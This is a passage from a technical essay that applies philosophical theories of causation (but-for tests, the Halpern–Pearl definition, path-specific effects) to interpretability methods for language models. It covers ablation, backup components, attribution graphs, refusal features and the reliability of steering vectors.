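Lewis knew that dependence was too narrow a standard, so he defined causation through chains of dependence. C causes E if a series of events leads from C to E and each depends on the one before. This works if the cause stops the backup early. Suppose Billy sees Suzy throw her rock and therefore does not throw his. The flight of Suzy's rock depended on her throw, and the bottle's breaking depended on the flight, because if the rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy would still not have thrown. But if both have thrown and Suzy's rock merely arrives first,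 Billy's rock would have broken the bottle even if hers had vanished at any point in its flight. The breaking therefore does not depend on any part of that flight, and Andreas and Günther conclude that Lewis's 1973 account fails in this case.

In the example of 1,000 prompts, 30 gave a harmful output with or without the component. On some of these, the component may have pushed toward a refusal but failed to produce one. On others, it may have produced the harmful answer, which a backup would have produced without it. The single-case effect is 0 in both situations.

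### Why dependence does not carry along a chain

Lewis's chains create a new problem. In Hall's example, the hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, so the chain makes the boulder a cause of his survival. Hitchcock quotes a similar case from Eells, in which a city power failure starts a university's backup generator, which keeps the library lights on. Each step depends on the previous one, but few people would say that the power failure caused the lights to be on.

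Sometimes people cannot agree on whether one event caused another. In another of Hitchcock's examples, an assassin called Captain shouts "fire!" to his assistant, who shoots at their victim. The victim hears the order, ducks and survives. Hitchcock asked many colleagues whether the order had caused the victim to survive. Many had no clear opinion, and the rest were evenly divided. He thinks they have nothing left to discover, because they agree about what would have happened if Captain had kept quiet or the victim had not ducked. Those facts are enough to decide, for example, that the victim owes Captain no thanks. By the same reasoning, engineers who agree on what a model does under every relevant intervention may not need to agree on whether to call a component a cause.

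If component 1 affects component 2, and component 2 affects the output, it does not follow that component 1 affects the output. Mueller, citing Halpern, says the inference is safe if every route from component 1 to the output passes through component 2 and component 1 alone can give component 2 any of its possible values. He thinks single neurons, attention heads or features are unlikely to meet this condition, because many others in the same layer influence the same later components.

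However, researchers who keep only components that affect the output directly miss part of the explanation. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. He and several colleagues had earlier traced how the model continues numbered lists and found a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but their diagram showed nothing that influenced this feature. Mueller used the same method to look for influences on the feature instead of on the output. He found features that detect particular numbers, which feed features that detect sequences of numbers, which feed features that detect increasing sequences.

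### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but allow parts of the situation to stay fixed while the cause changes. They describe a case with variables and equations that determine each variable from others. In the story where Suzy's rock arrives first, Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's does not hit, and the bottle breaks if either rock hits.

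Their earlier definitions allowed an investigator to change other variables to values they did not have, for instance by supposing that Billy never threw. This required a further condition to prevent his throw from counting as a cause too. In the modified definition, Halpern only permits her to freeze other variables at the values they actually had. Let $X$ be one or more variables with actual values $x$, and let $\varphi$ be the outcome. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

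- AC1: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually happened.
- AC2: there is a set of variables $W$, with actual values $w$, and an alternative setting $x'$, such that $\varphi$ would not happen if $X$ were $x'$ and $W$ stayed at $w$.
- AC3: no smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

If $W$ is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under this definition and the two earlier ones. The component is therefore a cause of the 10 outputs that depended on it, at least relative to the chosen replacement value. In Suzy's case, an investigator can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit, the bottle would have survived, so her throw was a cause. No similar choice makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does.

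A small network with a backup works in the same way. Let $x = 1$ be a signal from a certain prompt, $C$ the activity of the main component, $B$ the activity of the backup, and $G$ the logit gap between refusing and complying. The output is harmful if $G$ is negative. The equations are

$$C = x, \qquad B = \max(0,\ x - C), \qquad G = 1 - 2C - 2B.$$

The main component suppresses the backup, which becomes active only if the main component does not respond to the signal.

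| Run | $C$ | $B$ | $G$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0 | −1 | harmful |
| $C$ ablated | 0 | 1 | −1 | harmful |
| $C$ ablated, $B$ frozen at its actual value | 0 | 0 | 1 | refusal |

The main component was active and the output was harmful, so AC1 holds. AC2 holds because ablating $C$ with $B$ frozen at 0 gives a refusal. AC3 holds because $C$ is a single variable. The main component therefore caused the harmful output, although ordinary ablation left even the logit gap unchanged. The backup did not cause it, because its activity was 0 and any higher activity would only have pushed the gap further toward harm. A researcher can make the output depend on the backup by ablating the main component first, but the definition does not allow this because the main component was in fact active.

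Under this definition, a component is not a cause if it adds 0.5 to a gap that would otherwise be −3 and influences the output in no other way. The output is again harmful with or without the component, and ablating it lowers the gap further, so freezing other variables cannot turn the result into a refusal. The definition therefore separates the two situations that the 30 prompts may contain, which the single-case effect cannot do. It also means that 10 is only the minimum number of harmful outputs that the component caused.

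The modified definition treats overdetermination differently. If lightning and an arsonist's match would each suffice to burn down a forest, neither is a cause by itself. The two together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern also considers two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause of their death. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is. If it takes 50, only the two together are a cause.

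Contributions to a logit gap behave much like the pollutant. Two components that push toward harm can each be a but-for cause when the gap is barely negative, but when it is far below zero, possibly neither is, even though each contributes the same amount. A yes-or-no outcome can therefore be overdetermined whenever there is more than enough push toward harm, without any special arrangement of components.

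Andreas and Günther object that each of two sufficient causes ought to count as a cause by itself. In their own analysis, they start from a model that leaves open whether the effect occurs, then ask whether adding the cause would bring it about. This resembles patching a component's activity into a run that would otherwise be harmless, since both test whether something is sufficient for the effect rather than necessary.

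More seriously, the modified definition's verdicts can change when we describe a case in more detail. If we describe the hiker's case with three variables (whether the boulder falls, whether he ducks, and whether he lives), the boulder is not a cause of his survival, because without a boulder he lives whether or not he ducks. If we then add a variable for whether the boulder reaches the spot where he is standing, the verdict changes. When we hold that variable at "yes" while the boulder never falls, the hiker has no warning, does not duck and dies, so the boulder now counts as a cause of his survival.

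Halpern accepts that his definition gives such a result in a case with the same structure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. Under the definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival. Halpern responds by excluding scenarios that are less normal than what actually happened, such as one where the assassin adds the poison although there is no antidote. This works for people because we have expectations about how they behave, but it is harder to apply to a network. In the small network above, $C$ and $B$ are never both 0 when the signal is 1, so the run used to identify the main component as a cause is also abnormal. A rule that excluded every combination of activities the network cannot reach by itself would bring back the original problem with backups.

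The modified definition is also hard to apply in practice. Halpern shows that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under it is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. The number of sets of variables an investigator could freeze doubles with each variable she adds.

### What ablation misses in practice

Mueller argues that interpretability researchers run into the problems of Lewis's test without noticing, because they usually ablate components one at a time. He describes two neurons that both excite a third, whose activity levels off. Suppose the third neuron's activity is about 0.02 when neither is active, 0.98 when one is active alone, and almost exactly 1 when both are. Ablating just one of them lowers the activity by only about 0.02, so a researcher who tests them separately would probably dismiss both, even though the third neuron is nearly inactive without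 them.

Mueller also discusses preemption, which researchers have reported in language models. He says that simple ablation reveals the main component but not its backup, which appears only after the main component is gone. This is true if the backup compensates only partly. In the small network above, the backup compensates completely, and ablating either component alone has no effect.

Researchers could address this by ablating every combination of components, but that is rarely feasible. Even the 50 refusal neurons that Liu and colleagues ablated together have more than $10^{15}$ subsets. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a set of components step by step. He also recommends ablating the components already found to see whether others then begin to matter. In addition to ablating active components, he recommends injecting high activity into silent ones, so that a component counts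 if it is either necessary or sufficient for the behaviour. Finally, he proposes building small networks with known backups to test the methods.

Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expects that the effects of several components will usually add up, so that each makes a measurable difference. This is more reassuring if researchers measure logits than if they record only whether an output was harmful.

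*Representation in large language models* is more confident than Mueller that redundancy is widespread.

This 2025 paper calls redundancy ubiquitous in neural networks, and warns that a component may have had a role even if intervening on it leaves behaviour unchanged. Later experiments have had more mixed results. One way to detect redundancy is to compare the effect of ablating a group of components together with the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately. If either of two components can do the task alone, ablating one has no effect but ablating both has a large one, so the joint effect exceeds the sum. The joint effect is smaller than the sum when both components are needed, because ablating either one already has the full effect.

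Ablating components together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a language model with a specially designed feed-forward layer. Ablating one unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words barely changed the model's predictions, while ablating the units as a block had more than the sum of their separate effects. The paper attributes this to training, which spreads each feature across many units, and recommends ablating the feature's direction to remove it from all of them at once. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looks for the components that make models overstate their confidence. Ablating the ten most important components together had a much larger effect than ablating any one of them, but a smaller effect than the sum of the ten, so ablating one component at a time would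 not have missed them.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a backup. In each of four models, it identified a circuit, a subset of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. It then removed the circuit's connections and searched the rest of the model with the same method, but found no compact circuit that could take over. This is evidence against a compact backup, but the search could have missed one that was spread thinly over the rest of the model.

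*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) came closest to an exhaustive test by examining every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative sets of neurons that could explain an answer were common when the model was unsure of it and less common when the model was confident. When a model is unsure, the logits of the competing answers are close together, so many different small changes may be enough to switch the answer. The alternative sets therefore do not necessarily show overdetermination, which one would expect more often in confident answers, where the combined push toward the answer is larger than it needs to be. The study also found that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activity with activity from other inputs gave completely different results for the same neurons, so the result of even an exhaustive search depends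 on the replacement value.

For larger numbers of components, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) replaces the exhaustive search with sampling. Its method divides a model's weights into small parts and tries to identify those that matter for a given output. The output has to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts is partially or completely removed. Testing only the removal of all of them together would miss pairs of parts whose effects cancel out. There are far too many combinations to try, so the method draws some at random and uses an optimiser to search for others that disturb the output as much as possible.

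## The view that a cause acts along a path to the output

If a component raises the chance of a harmful output by one route and lowers it by another, ablation measures only the net effect. On the path view, a component is a cause of an output if its influence actually reached the output, so an investigator has to trace the route. Suzy's throw broke the bottle because her rock flew from her hand to the glass, even if Billy's rock would have broken it had she not thrown.

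### Processes that connect a cause to its effect

The philosopher Phil Dowe and, in his later work, Salmon put this view in physical terms, using conserved quantities such as momentum, energy and electric charge. *The Conserved Quantity Theory of Causation and Chance Raising* (Dowe, 1999) sets out Salmon's definitions. A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that carries some amount of a conserved quantity. A causal interaction is a meeting of such paths at which the objects exchange some of that quantity. When one billiard ball sets another rolling, an unbroken line of processes and interactions connects the first ball's momentum with the second's.

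Under this theory, the squirrel's kick counts as a cause without any appeal to probabilities, because the kick changed the ball's momentum and one can trace the ball's path from there into the cup. But the theory counts too many things as causes. In an example from Dowe, someone runs a heater in a cold room for an hour, then someone else opens the window and the temperature drops to 2°C. An unbroken process links the heater to the final temperature, so under the theory the heater is a cause of the room's being unbearably cold. The same problem arises with the sprayed plant.

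Dowe suggests combining processes with probabilities, so that an event causes an effect if a process actually connects them and the event would raise the chance of the effect if that process were the only path between them. Dowe's example is an atom of lead-210, which can turn into thallium-206 by two routes. If it first becomes mercury, thallium is certain to follow. If it first becomes bismuth, which is far more likely, the chance of thallium is only 5 in 10 million. Suppose an atom becomes bismuth and then thallium. The decay to bismuth ruled out the route that would have made thallium certain, but it still counts as a cause because it led to the thallium and would have raised the chance of thallium if the bismuth route were the only one.

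On this proposal, as Sober wanted, the kick caused the ball to go in and the spraying did not cause the plant to survive. However, the second verdict depends on how one counts paths. If the healthy life the plant would have had is a separate path, which the spraying blocked, then the spraying raises the chance of survival along the remaining path. Dowe does not adopt the proposal himself, because he thinks philosophers should explain chance in terms of causation rather than the reverse.

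Jonathan Schaffer arrived at a similar idea from cases in which an event raises the probability of an outcome without causing it. In *Overlappings* (Schaffer 2000), Merlin casts a spell with a 50% chance of turning the king and the prince into frogs. Morgana independently casts one with a 50% chance of turning the prince and the queen into frogs. The king and the prince become frogs, and the queen does not. Morgana's spell raised the prince's chance of becoming a frog from 50% to 75%, but it failed, since otherwise the queen would have become a frog too. Schaffer later proposed that a cause raises the probability of the process that actually produces the effect. Morgana's spell did not raise the probability that Merlin's would work, so it was not a cause on this account.

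The physical theory is difficult to apply to a neural network. A neuron's activity is not a conserved quantity, since thousands of later neurons can take it as input without reducing it. The chip that runs the network conserves energy and charge, but it uses electricity even to compute an activity of zero, so tracing the current would connect almost every component to every output. A path in a network has to consist of steps in the computation where one value depends on another.

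A second difficulty is that some causes work by removing an obstacle. Dowe's *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* describes a woman who hides a man's medicine, and he dies. No process runs from the hidden medicine to his death. She prevented the medicine from preventing his death, which philosophers call double prevention. A component that switches off a model's refusal brings about a harmful output in the same way.

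Ned Hall concluded from such cases that "cause" stands for two different relations. One is dependence, which the but-for test detects. The other is production, in which a connected series of events leads from the first event to the second. The man's death depended on the hiding of the medicine but was not produced by it. Suzy's throw produced the break, although the break did not depend on her throw because Billy's rock was right behind hers.

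Dowe takes a stricter view and calls double prevention "quasi-causation", by which he means that genuine causation would have occurred if things had gone differently. One surprising result is that holding someone's head under water only quasi-causes her death, because it works by keeping oxygen from her. But Dowe accepts that the two relations serve the same practical purposes, including explanation and arguably moral responsibility, and that the distinction matters only in metaphysics. Schaffer argues against him in the same book that such cases have everything we could want from causation. On either view, an engineer who finds that a component suppressed refusal would want to repair it.

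### The pill that both causes and prevents thrombosis

The standard example of opposed paths comes from Germund Hesslow (1976). Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, a clot in a blood vessel, through a chemical they produce in the blood. But they also prevent pregnancy, which is a stronger cause of thrombosis, so taking them may make a woman less likely to have one. *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation* (Glynn 2011) discusses a woman who takes the pill, does not become pregnant and later has a thrombosis. If doctors can trace the chemistry from the pill to the clot, the pill caused it, even though it did not make a clot more likely overall.

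In *A Tale of Two Effects*, Hitchcock (2001) distinguishes the net effect of the pill from its component effects. The net effect is its influence along all routes together, and a component effect is its influence along one of them. The pill can have a negative net effect on thrombosis and a positive component effect through the blood chemical. People who disagree about whether it prevents thrombosis may have different effects in mind.

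Glynn isolates the component effect by holding the other route fixed at what actually happened. Jane was not pregnant, so he compares

$$P(\text{clot} \mid \text{pill, not pregnant}) > P(\text{clot} \mid \text{no pill, not pregnant}).$$

The inequality holds because, among women who are not pregnant, the pill has only its harmful influence. In general, $C$ has a positive component effect on $E$ if there is some set of variables $S$, with actual values $s$, such that

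$$P(E \mid C \text{ and } S = s) > P(E \mid \text{not-}C \text{ and } S = s).$$

Glynn calls a route active if the effect still depends on the cause when the other routes stay at their actual values. He takes the term from Hitchcock's *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (2001). Glynn's idea resembles the freezing step in the Halpern–Pearl definition, but it uses probabilities.

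In another of Glynn's examples, Suzy and Billy want to cross a rickety bridge. Billy, who is heavier, will certainly cross if Suzy does not, but if she crosses he tosses a coin to decide. She crosses, he crosses too because of the toss, and the bridge collapses under them. Her decision may have made a collapse less likely, because it gave Billy a chance of staying off. But given that he did cross, her weight made a collapse more likely, and she was one of its causes. If a third person, as heavy as Billy, decided in the same way, holding fixed the crossing of only one of these two might not reveal Suzy's contribution, so Glynn allows $S$ to contain several variables.

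Glynn also has to exclude events later than the effect from $S$. Suppose a water main bursts and floods a neighbourhood while a nearby levee holds. Each had a small, independent chance of bursting, and either burst would have caused the flood. If we hold the flood fixed, the burst main raises the probability that the levee held from 0 to 99%, because without a burst main the flood could only have come from the levee. But the main did not affect the levee. A researcher who sets a value inside a network does not face this particular problem, because setting a later component's value leaves earlier components unchanged.

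He also restricts the variables to ones that represent reasonably natural events. Otherwise a philosopher could define an artificial event, "either $C$ does not occur or $E$ does", and make any $C$ look relevant to any $E$ by holding that event fixed. This restriction is harder to apply to a network, because any weighted combination of neurons defines a direction in activation space and researchers have no agreed test for which directions are natural.

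A positive component effect does not by itself make something a cause. Suppose Tom hits a cricket ball toward a window, someone else catches it, and a third person's stone breaks the window a moment later. Tom's shot raised the probability that the window would break, but the catch blocked the path from the shot to the window. Glynn says that the catch neutralised the component effect. Given that the ball never hit the window, whether Tom hit the ball makes no difference to whether the window breaks. Tom's shot also did not cause the ball's failure to reach the window. An investigator who finds that a component usually promotes harm along a certain path must therefore check that the path was not blocked on the run in question.

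### A feature with two opposed paths

Suppose that a feature represents a dangerous topic, and that it influences the output in two ways. It triggers refusal 90% of the time, and it makes the rest of the model more likely to supply dangerous details. If refusal fires, the output is never harmful. If refusal stays silent, harm follows with probability 0.8. Without the feature, refusal never fires, but harm has a probability of only 0.2. With the feature, the total probability of harm is

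$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08,$$

compared with 0.20 without it. The net effect is −0.12, so this is a rate-lowering component. But if refusal is silent in both cases, the feature raises the probability of harm from 0.2 to 0.8.

On Glynn's account, the second comparison is the relevant one for a harmful output, because refusal was inactive in every run that produced one. The feature therefore has a positive component effect on each of these outputs, and it is a cause unless something cut the path. The feature made it less likely that refusal would stay inactive, just as Suzy in the bridge example made it less likely that Billy would cross, but both happened anyway. Glynn thinks an effect can also occur despite its cause, in the sense that the cause's net effect was to make it less likely, although it sounds odd to assert both at once.

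The size of each path's contribution depends on the state of the other path. In *Path-Specific Effects*, Weinberger builds on Pearl's definitions to ask how changing a cause would alter the outcome if only one path transmitted the change. For the feature, this means that refusal responds as if the feature had one value while the rest of the model receives another. If refusal fires as often as it does with the feature, but the rest of the model receives the replacement value, the probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The four combinations are as follows.

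| | Refusal responds as with the feature | Refusal responds as without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model receives the feature | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Rest of the model receives the replacement | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Write $H(x, r)$ for the probability of harm when the rest of the model receives the feature ($x = 1$) or the replacement ($x = 0$), and refusal responds as it would to $r$. The net effect then splits into a direct part and a part that travels through refusal:

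$$H(1,1) - H(0,0) = \underbrace{[H(1,0) - H(0,0)]}_{+0.60} + \underbrace{[H(1,1) - H(1,0)]}_{-0.72} = -0.12.$$

It can equally be split the other way:

$$H(1,1) - H(0,0) = \underbrace{[H(1,1) - H(0,1)]}_{+0.06} + \underbrace{[H(0,1) - H(0,0)]}_{-0.18} = -0.12.$$

The direct effect is +0.60 if a researcher starts from the ablated model and adds the feature along the direct path, but only +0.06 if she starts from the intact model and removes the feature along that path. Weinberger calls the first effect sufficient and the second necessary. They differ because the direct path has no effect on the output once refusal fires. Adding the two sufficient effects, +0.60 and −0.18, would give +0.42, which has the wrong sign and size for the total effect. A published path-specific effect is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states whether the researchers started from the ablated or the intact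 model.

A developer can also use the table to find a way to reduce harm. Removing the feature would raise the rate of harm from 8% to 20%, but removing only its direct influence, while leaving its connection to refusal intact, would lower the rate to 2%. A developer who knew only the net effect would have no reason to look for this improvement.

### What may be held fixed

Philosophers disagree about whether one may hold fixed something that the cause itself influences. According to Weinberger, Eells said that one never may. Holding an intermediate step fixed can hide the effect of the cause, as in the earlier example of smoking and tar. If the feature influenced the output only through refusal, holding refusal fixed would hide that influence too.

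Cartwright replied that in Hesslow's case one should hold pregnancy fixed, but only for women whose failure to become pregnant was not due to the pill. To apply this rule, one must already know what caused what in each woman, which is the kind of fact an investigator of a single harmful output is trying to find out. Glynn's rule doesn't require this knowledge, because it needs only one suitable set of variables held at their actual values.

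Weinberger thinks both sides of the older debate were wrong to look for differences between groups of women. On his account, the relevant question is how the same woman would respond if a change reached her along one path and not the other. He also objects that Hitchcock doesn't say at what value to hold the other path. In the example, the direct effect is +0.60 if refusal is held silent and 0 if it is held active. For a single output, Glynn resolves this by holding the other path at its actual value. For a rate, Weinberger lets refusal vary as it would have with or without the feature.

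Researchers can make these comparisons in neural networks because they can send different values of one component to different parts of the model. But the combination that gives 2% never occurs in the model's normal operation. Refusal behaves as though the feature were active while the rest of the model behaves as though it were not, and the later layers may respond unpredictably to the mixture. Ordinary ablation has a different disadvantage, because the rest of the network can adjust to it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, altered attention heads that carried a name from earlier in a text. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect other heads had been compensating.

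### Three ways to trace a path in a network

Three interpretability methods trace a component's influence, and the feature in the example shows how they differ. Suppose the first token of the response is either harmful or harmless, and let $D$ be the harmful token's logit minus the harmless one's. A probability of 0.2 for the harmful token corresponds to $D = -1.4$ and a probability of 0.8 to $D = 1.4$, so the feature directly adds 2.8 to $D$. Suppose also that the wording of the prompt determines whether refusal fires, and that when it fires it subtracts 10 from $D$, which makes a harmful token almost impossible.

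Direct logit attribution is the simplest of the three methods. The final vector in a transformer is a sum of contributions, so a researcher can calculate how much the vector that one component added to the residual stream directly changes each logit. She holds the rescaling at the end of the network at its actual value, multiplies the component's vector by the weights that turn the final vector into the harmful token's logit, does the same for the harmless token, and subtracts the second result from the first. For the feature, the difference is +2.8, which favors the harmful token, whether or not refusal fires. The method misses the feature's protective effect because it ignores how later components respond to the feature.

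Path patching measures one route at a time by intervention. The researcher runs the prompt normally and saves all the activities. She then runs the model again, passing the feature's replacement value only to one chosen receiver and keeping the components on other routes at their saved values. If the receiver is the final calculation of the logits, the feature's contribution is again +2.8. If the receiver is refusal, she lets refusal respond and passes its new activity on to the output. On a prompt where refusal normally fires, it now stops firing and $D$ rises by 10, so the feature's contribution through refusal is −10. In this example the contributions through the two routes add up exactly when she measures logits, but they did not add up so simply for the probabilities of harm, which can't fall below zero however strongly refusal fires.

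The third method, the attribution graph, maps many routes at once for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one. They first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks using features, of which only about a hundred are active at each token. For a given prompt, they substitute these features for the neurons and add error terms that make up for whatever the imitation gets wrong. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where each head takes its information from, and the rescaling steps. The direct influence of one feature on another is then linear, and the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

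$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them. All the edges into a feature add up to its input. Finally, a pruning step removes nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, which typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10.

On a prompt where refusal is active, the graph contains a positive edge from the dangerous-topic feature to the harmful token. It also contains a positive edge from that feature to refusal and a negative edge from refusal to the harmful token, so the indirect path is negative. On a prompt where refusal is inactive, only the direct edge remains. The table gives the feature's contribution to $D$ under each method, with ordinary ablation for comparison.

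| Method | Refusal silent | Refusal active |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Path patching, direct route | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Path patching, route through refusal | 0 | −10 |
| Attribution graph | positive edge only | positive edge and negative route |
| Ordinary ablation | +2.8 | −7.2 |

An investigator who starts from a harmful output is nearly always looking at the first column, where every method finds either a push toward harm or no effect. If she removed the feature for that reason, she would more than double the rate of harm.

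In the first column, ablation agrees with the path methods because refusal is inactive with or without the feature. They can disagree when refusal fires weakly. If refusal subtracts only 4 on some prompt, the probability of a harmful token is about 7% with the feature and 20% without it. If the model still samples the harmful token, then under the single-prompt probability view it does so despite the feature, which made that token less likely on that prompt. But with refusal frozen at its weak level, removing the feature would lower the probability from 7% to about 0.5%, so the feature is a cause under the path view.

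### What attribution graphs leave out

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. One graph suggested that the model used a representation of Texas to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that their published examples are successes.

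Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs with ablations more systematically. Scores that included routes through several features predicted an ablation's effect on the output significantly better than scores from direct edges alone, which is evidence against relying on direct logit attribution. For the influence of one feature on another, the rank correlation between the graph and the ablations was 0.72. However, after an intervention, the imitation diverged further from the real model at each layer, so there is less reason to trust long routes than short ones.

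The graph also omits inactive features, which is a more serious problem for the study of harmful outputs. Suppose another component detects a request for fiction and suppresses refusal. The harmful output may depend on this suppressor, because refusal would have fired without it. But refusal is inactive, so the graph leaves out both refusal and the route through it from the suppressor to the output. This is another case of double prevention, and the graph leaves it out for much the same reason that Dowe's theory does, because nothing active connects the suppressor to the harm.

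Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show only active features by default, and that a feature's inactivity may be essential to a response. A researcher who already suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph, but the model has tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing pairs of prompts and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. For a harmful answer, this would mean finding a similar request that the model refuses and checking which refusal features are missing from the harmful run. They also suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on, which would find a refusal feature that one suppressor was keeping inactive.

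The original graphs took attention patterns as given, so they could not explain why a head had copied information from one place rather than another. Kamath and colleagues later extended them to trace which pairs of features made a head attend to a position. Their method also calculates negative influences on attention, but researchers still have to find the important ones by inspection. According to its May 2026 description, the open-source program *circuit-tracer* still computes the influence of non-zero features only. Users can set any feature to an arbitrary value, so they can test a possible suppressor by hand if they have some other reason to suspect it.

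## Whether one component prevents harm on some inputs and causes it on others

A component that lowers the rate of harmful outputs passes the but-for test for causing one only on a prompt where its effect is the opposite of its average effect. The 1,000-prompt example includes ten such prompts by assumption. The most detailed evidence on how common they are in real models comes from steering experiments, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a chosen way.

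### How often steering backfires

Researchers usually build steering vectors by a method called Contrastive Activation Addition. They collect questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour they want to encourage. For honesty, a question might be "Is the sky often blue?", with the answers "Yes" and "No". They run the model on each question with each answer appended, record the residual stream at one layer, and subtract. The steering vector is the average difference,

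$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\big],$$

where $a(x, y)$ is the recorded activity, $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ is the other answer. On new questions, they add $\lambda s$ to the residual stream, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. They then measure how far this moves $m(x)$, the logit of the desired answer minus the logit of the other one:

$$\Delta m(x) = m_{\text{steered}}(x) - m_{\text{unsteered}}(x).$$

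This is a single-case effect measured in logits. If the effect is positive on average but negative for a particular question, steering has backfired on that question.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how steering affected individual questions in 40 datasets on behaviours such as flattering the user. They tested two open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they tried seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a line to the logit differences. A negative slope meant steering had backfired. The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative. In some cases, the same vector pushed two clusters of questions in opposite directions.

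Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on 36 datasets, using only Llama 2 7B Chat. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others at a steering strength of 1. On average across the datasets, steering moved the logits in the intended direction with all seven formats they used for the training questions. But the logits moved the opposite way on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

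These shares indicate how much the effects vary compared with their average. If the effects in a dataset followed a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share with the wrong sign would be $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 3% would mean that $\sigma$ is about half of $\mu$, and a share of one third would mean that $\sigma$ is about 2.3 times $\mu$. A share of 50% would mean that the average effect is zero. This is only a rough guide, because effects that form two clusters don't follow a normal distribution.

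### Why the effect changes sign

Braun and colleagues give a geometric explanation. For a small push, the effect on a question is approximately

$$\Delta m(x) \approx \lambda\, g(x) \cdot s,$$

where $g(x)$ is the direction in activation space along which $m(x)$ rises fastest. The product is negative if $g(x)$ and $s$ are more than 90 degrees apart. The steering vector is the same for every question, but $g(x)$ can differ from one question to the next.

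Suppose activation space has two dimensions, and the differences for three questions are (4, 0), (1, 3) and (−2, 0). Suppose also that the model's answer to each question depends on its activity along that question's difference. The average difference is (1, 1), and its dot products with the three differences are 4, 4 and −2. Adding the average therefore moves the model away from the desired answer on the third question. If the differences were (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1) instead, the average would be (2, 0), all three dot products would be 4, and steering would work on every question.

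To test this idea, Braun and colleagues calculated the cosine of the angle between the steering vector and each question's difference. The cosine is 1 if two directions coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Datasets with higher cosines had larger average effects and fewer reversals. The researchers also measured where the recorded activity lay along the line between its averages for desired and undesired answers. The activity formed two tight, separate groups in datasets that were easy to steer, but the groups overlapped in the others, so the position along the line was a poor guide to which behaviour the model was representing. Braun (2025) concludes in a thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that one fixed direction is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour.

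Some reversals arise from how the answers are labelled. Tan and colleagues randomly labelled the two answers "A" and "B", so each letter marked the desired answer equally often. They still found that many vectors worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". A vector that only pushed the model toward "B" would appear to work on the half of the questions where "B" was the desired answer and to backfire on the rest. Such reversals are weak evidence about harmful text, which has no answer letters. The letters and the "Yes" and "No" labels accounted for much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

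### From steering vectors to a model's own components

In these tests, steering can lower a question's logit difference without making it negative, so the answer may stay the same. The share of questions whose logit difference fell is therefore an upper limit on the share of answers that steering changed for the worse, and the true share could be much lower.

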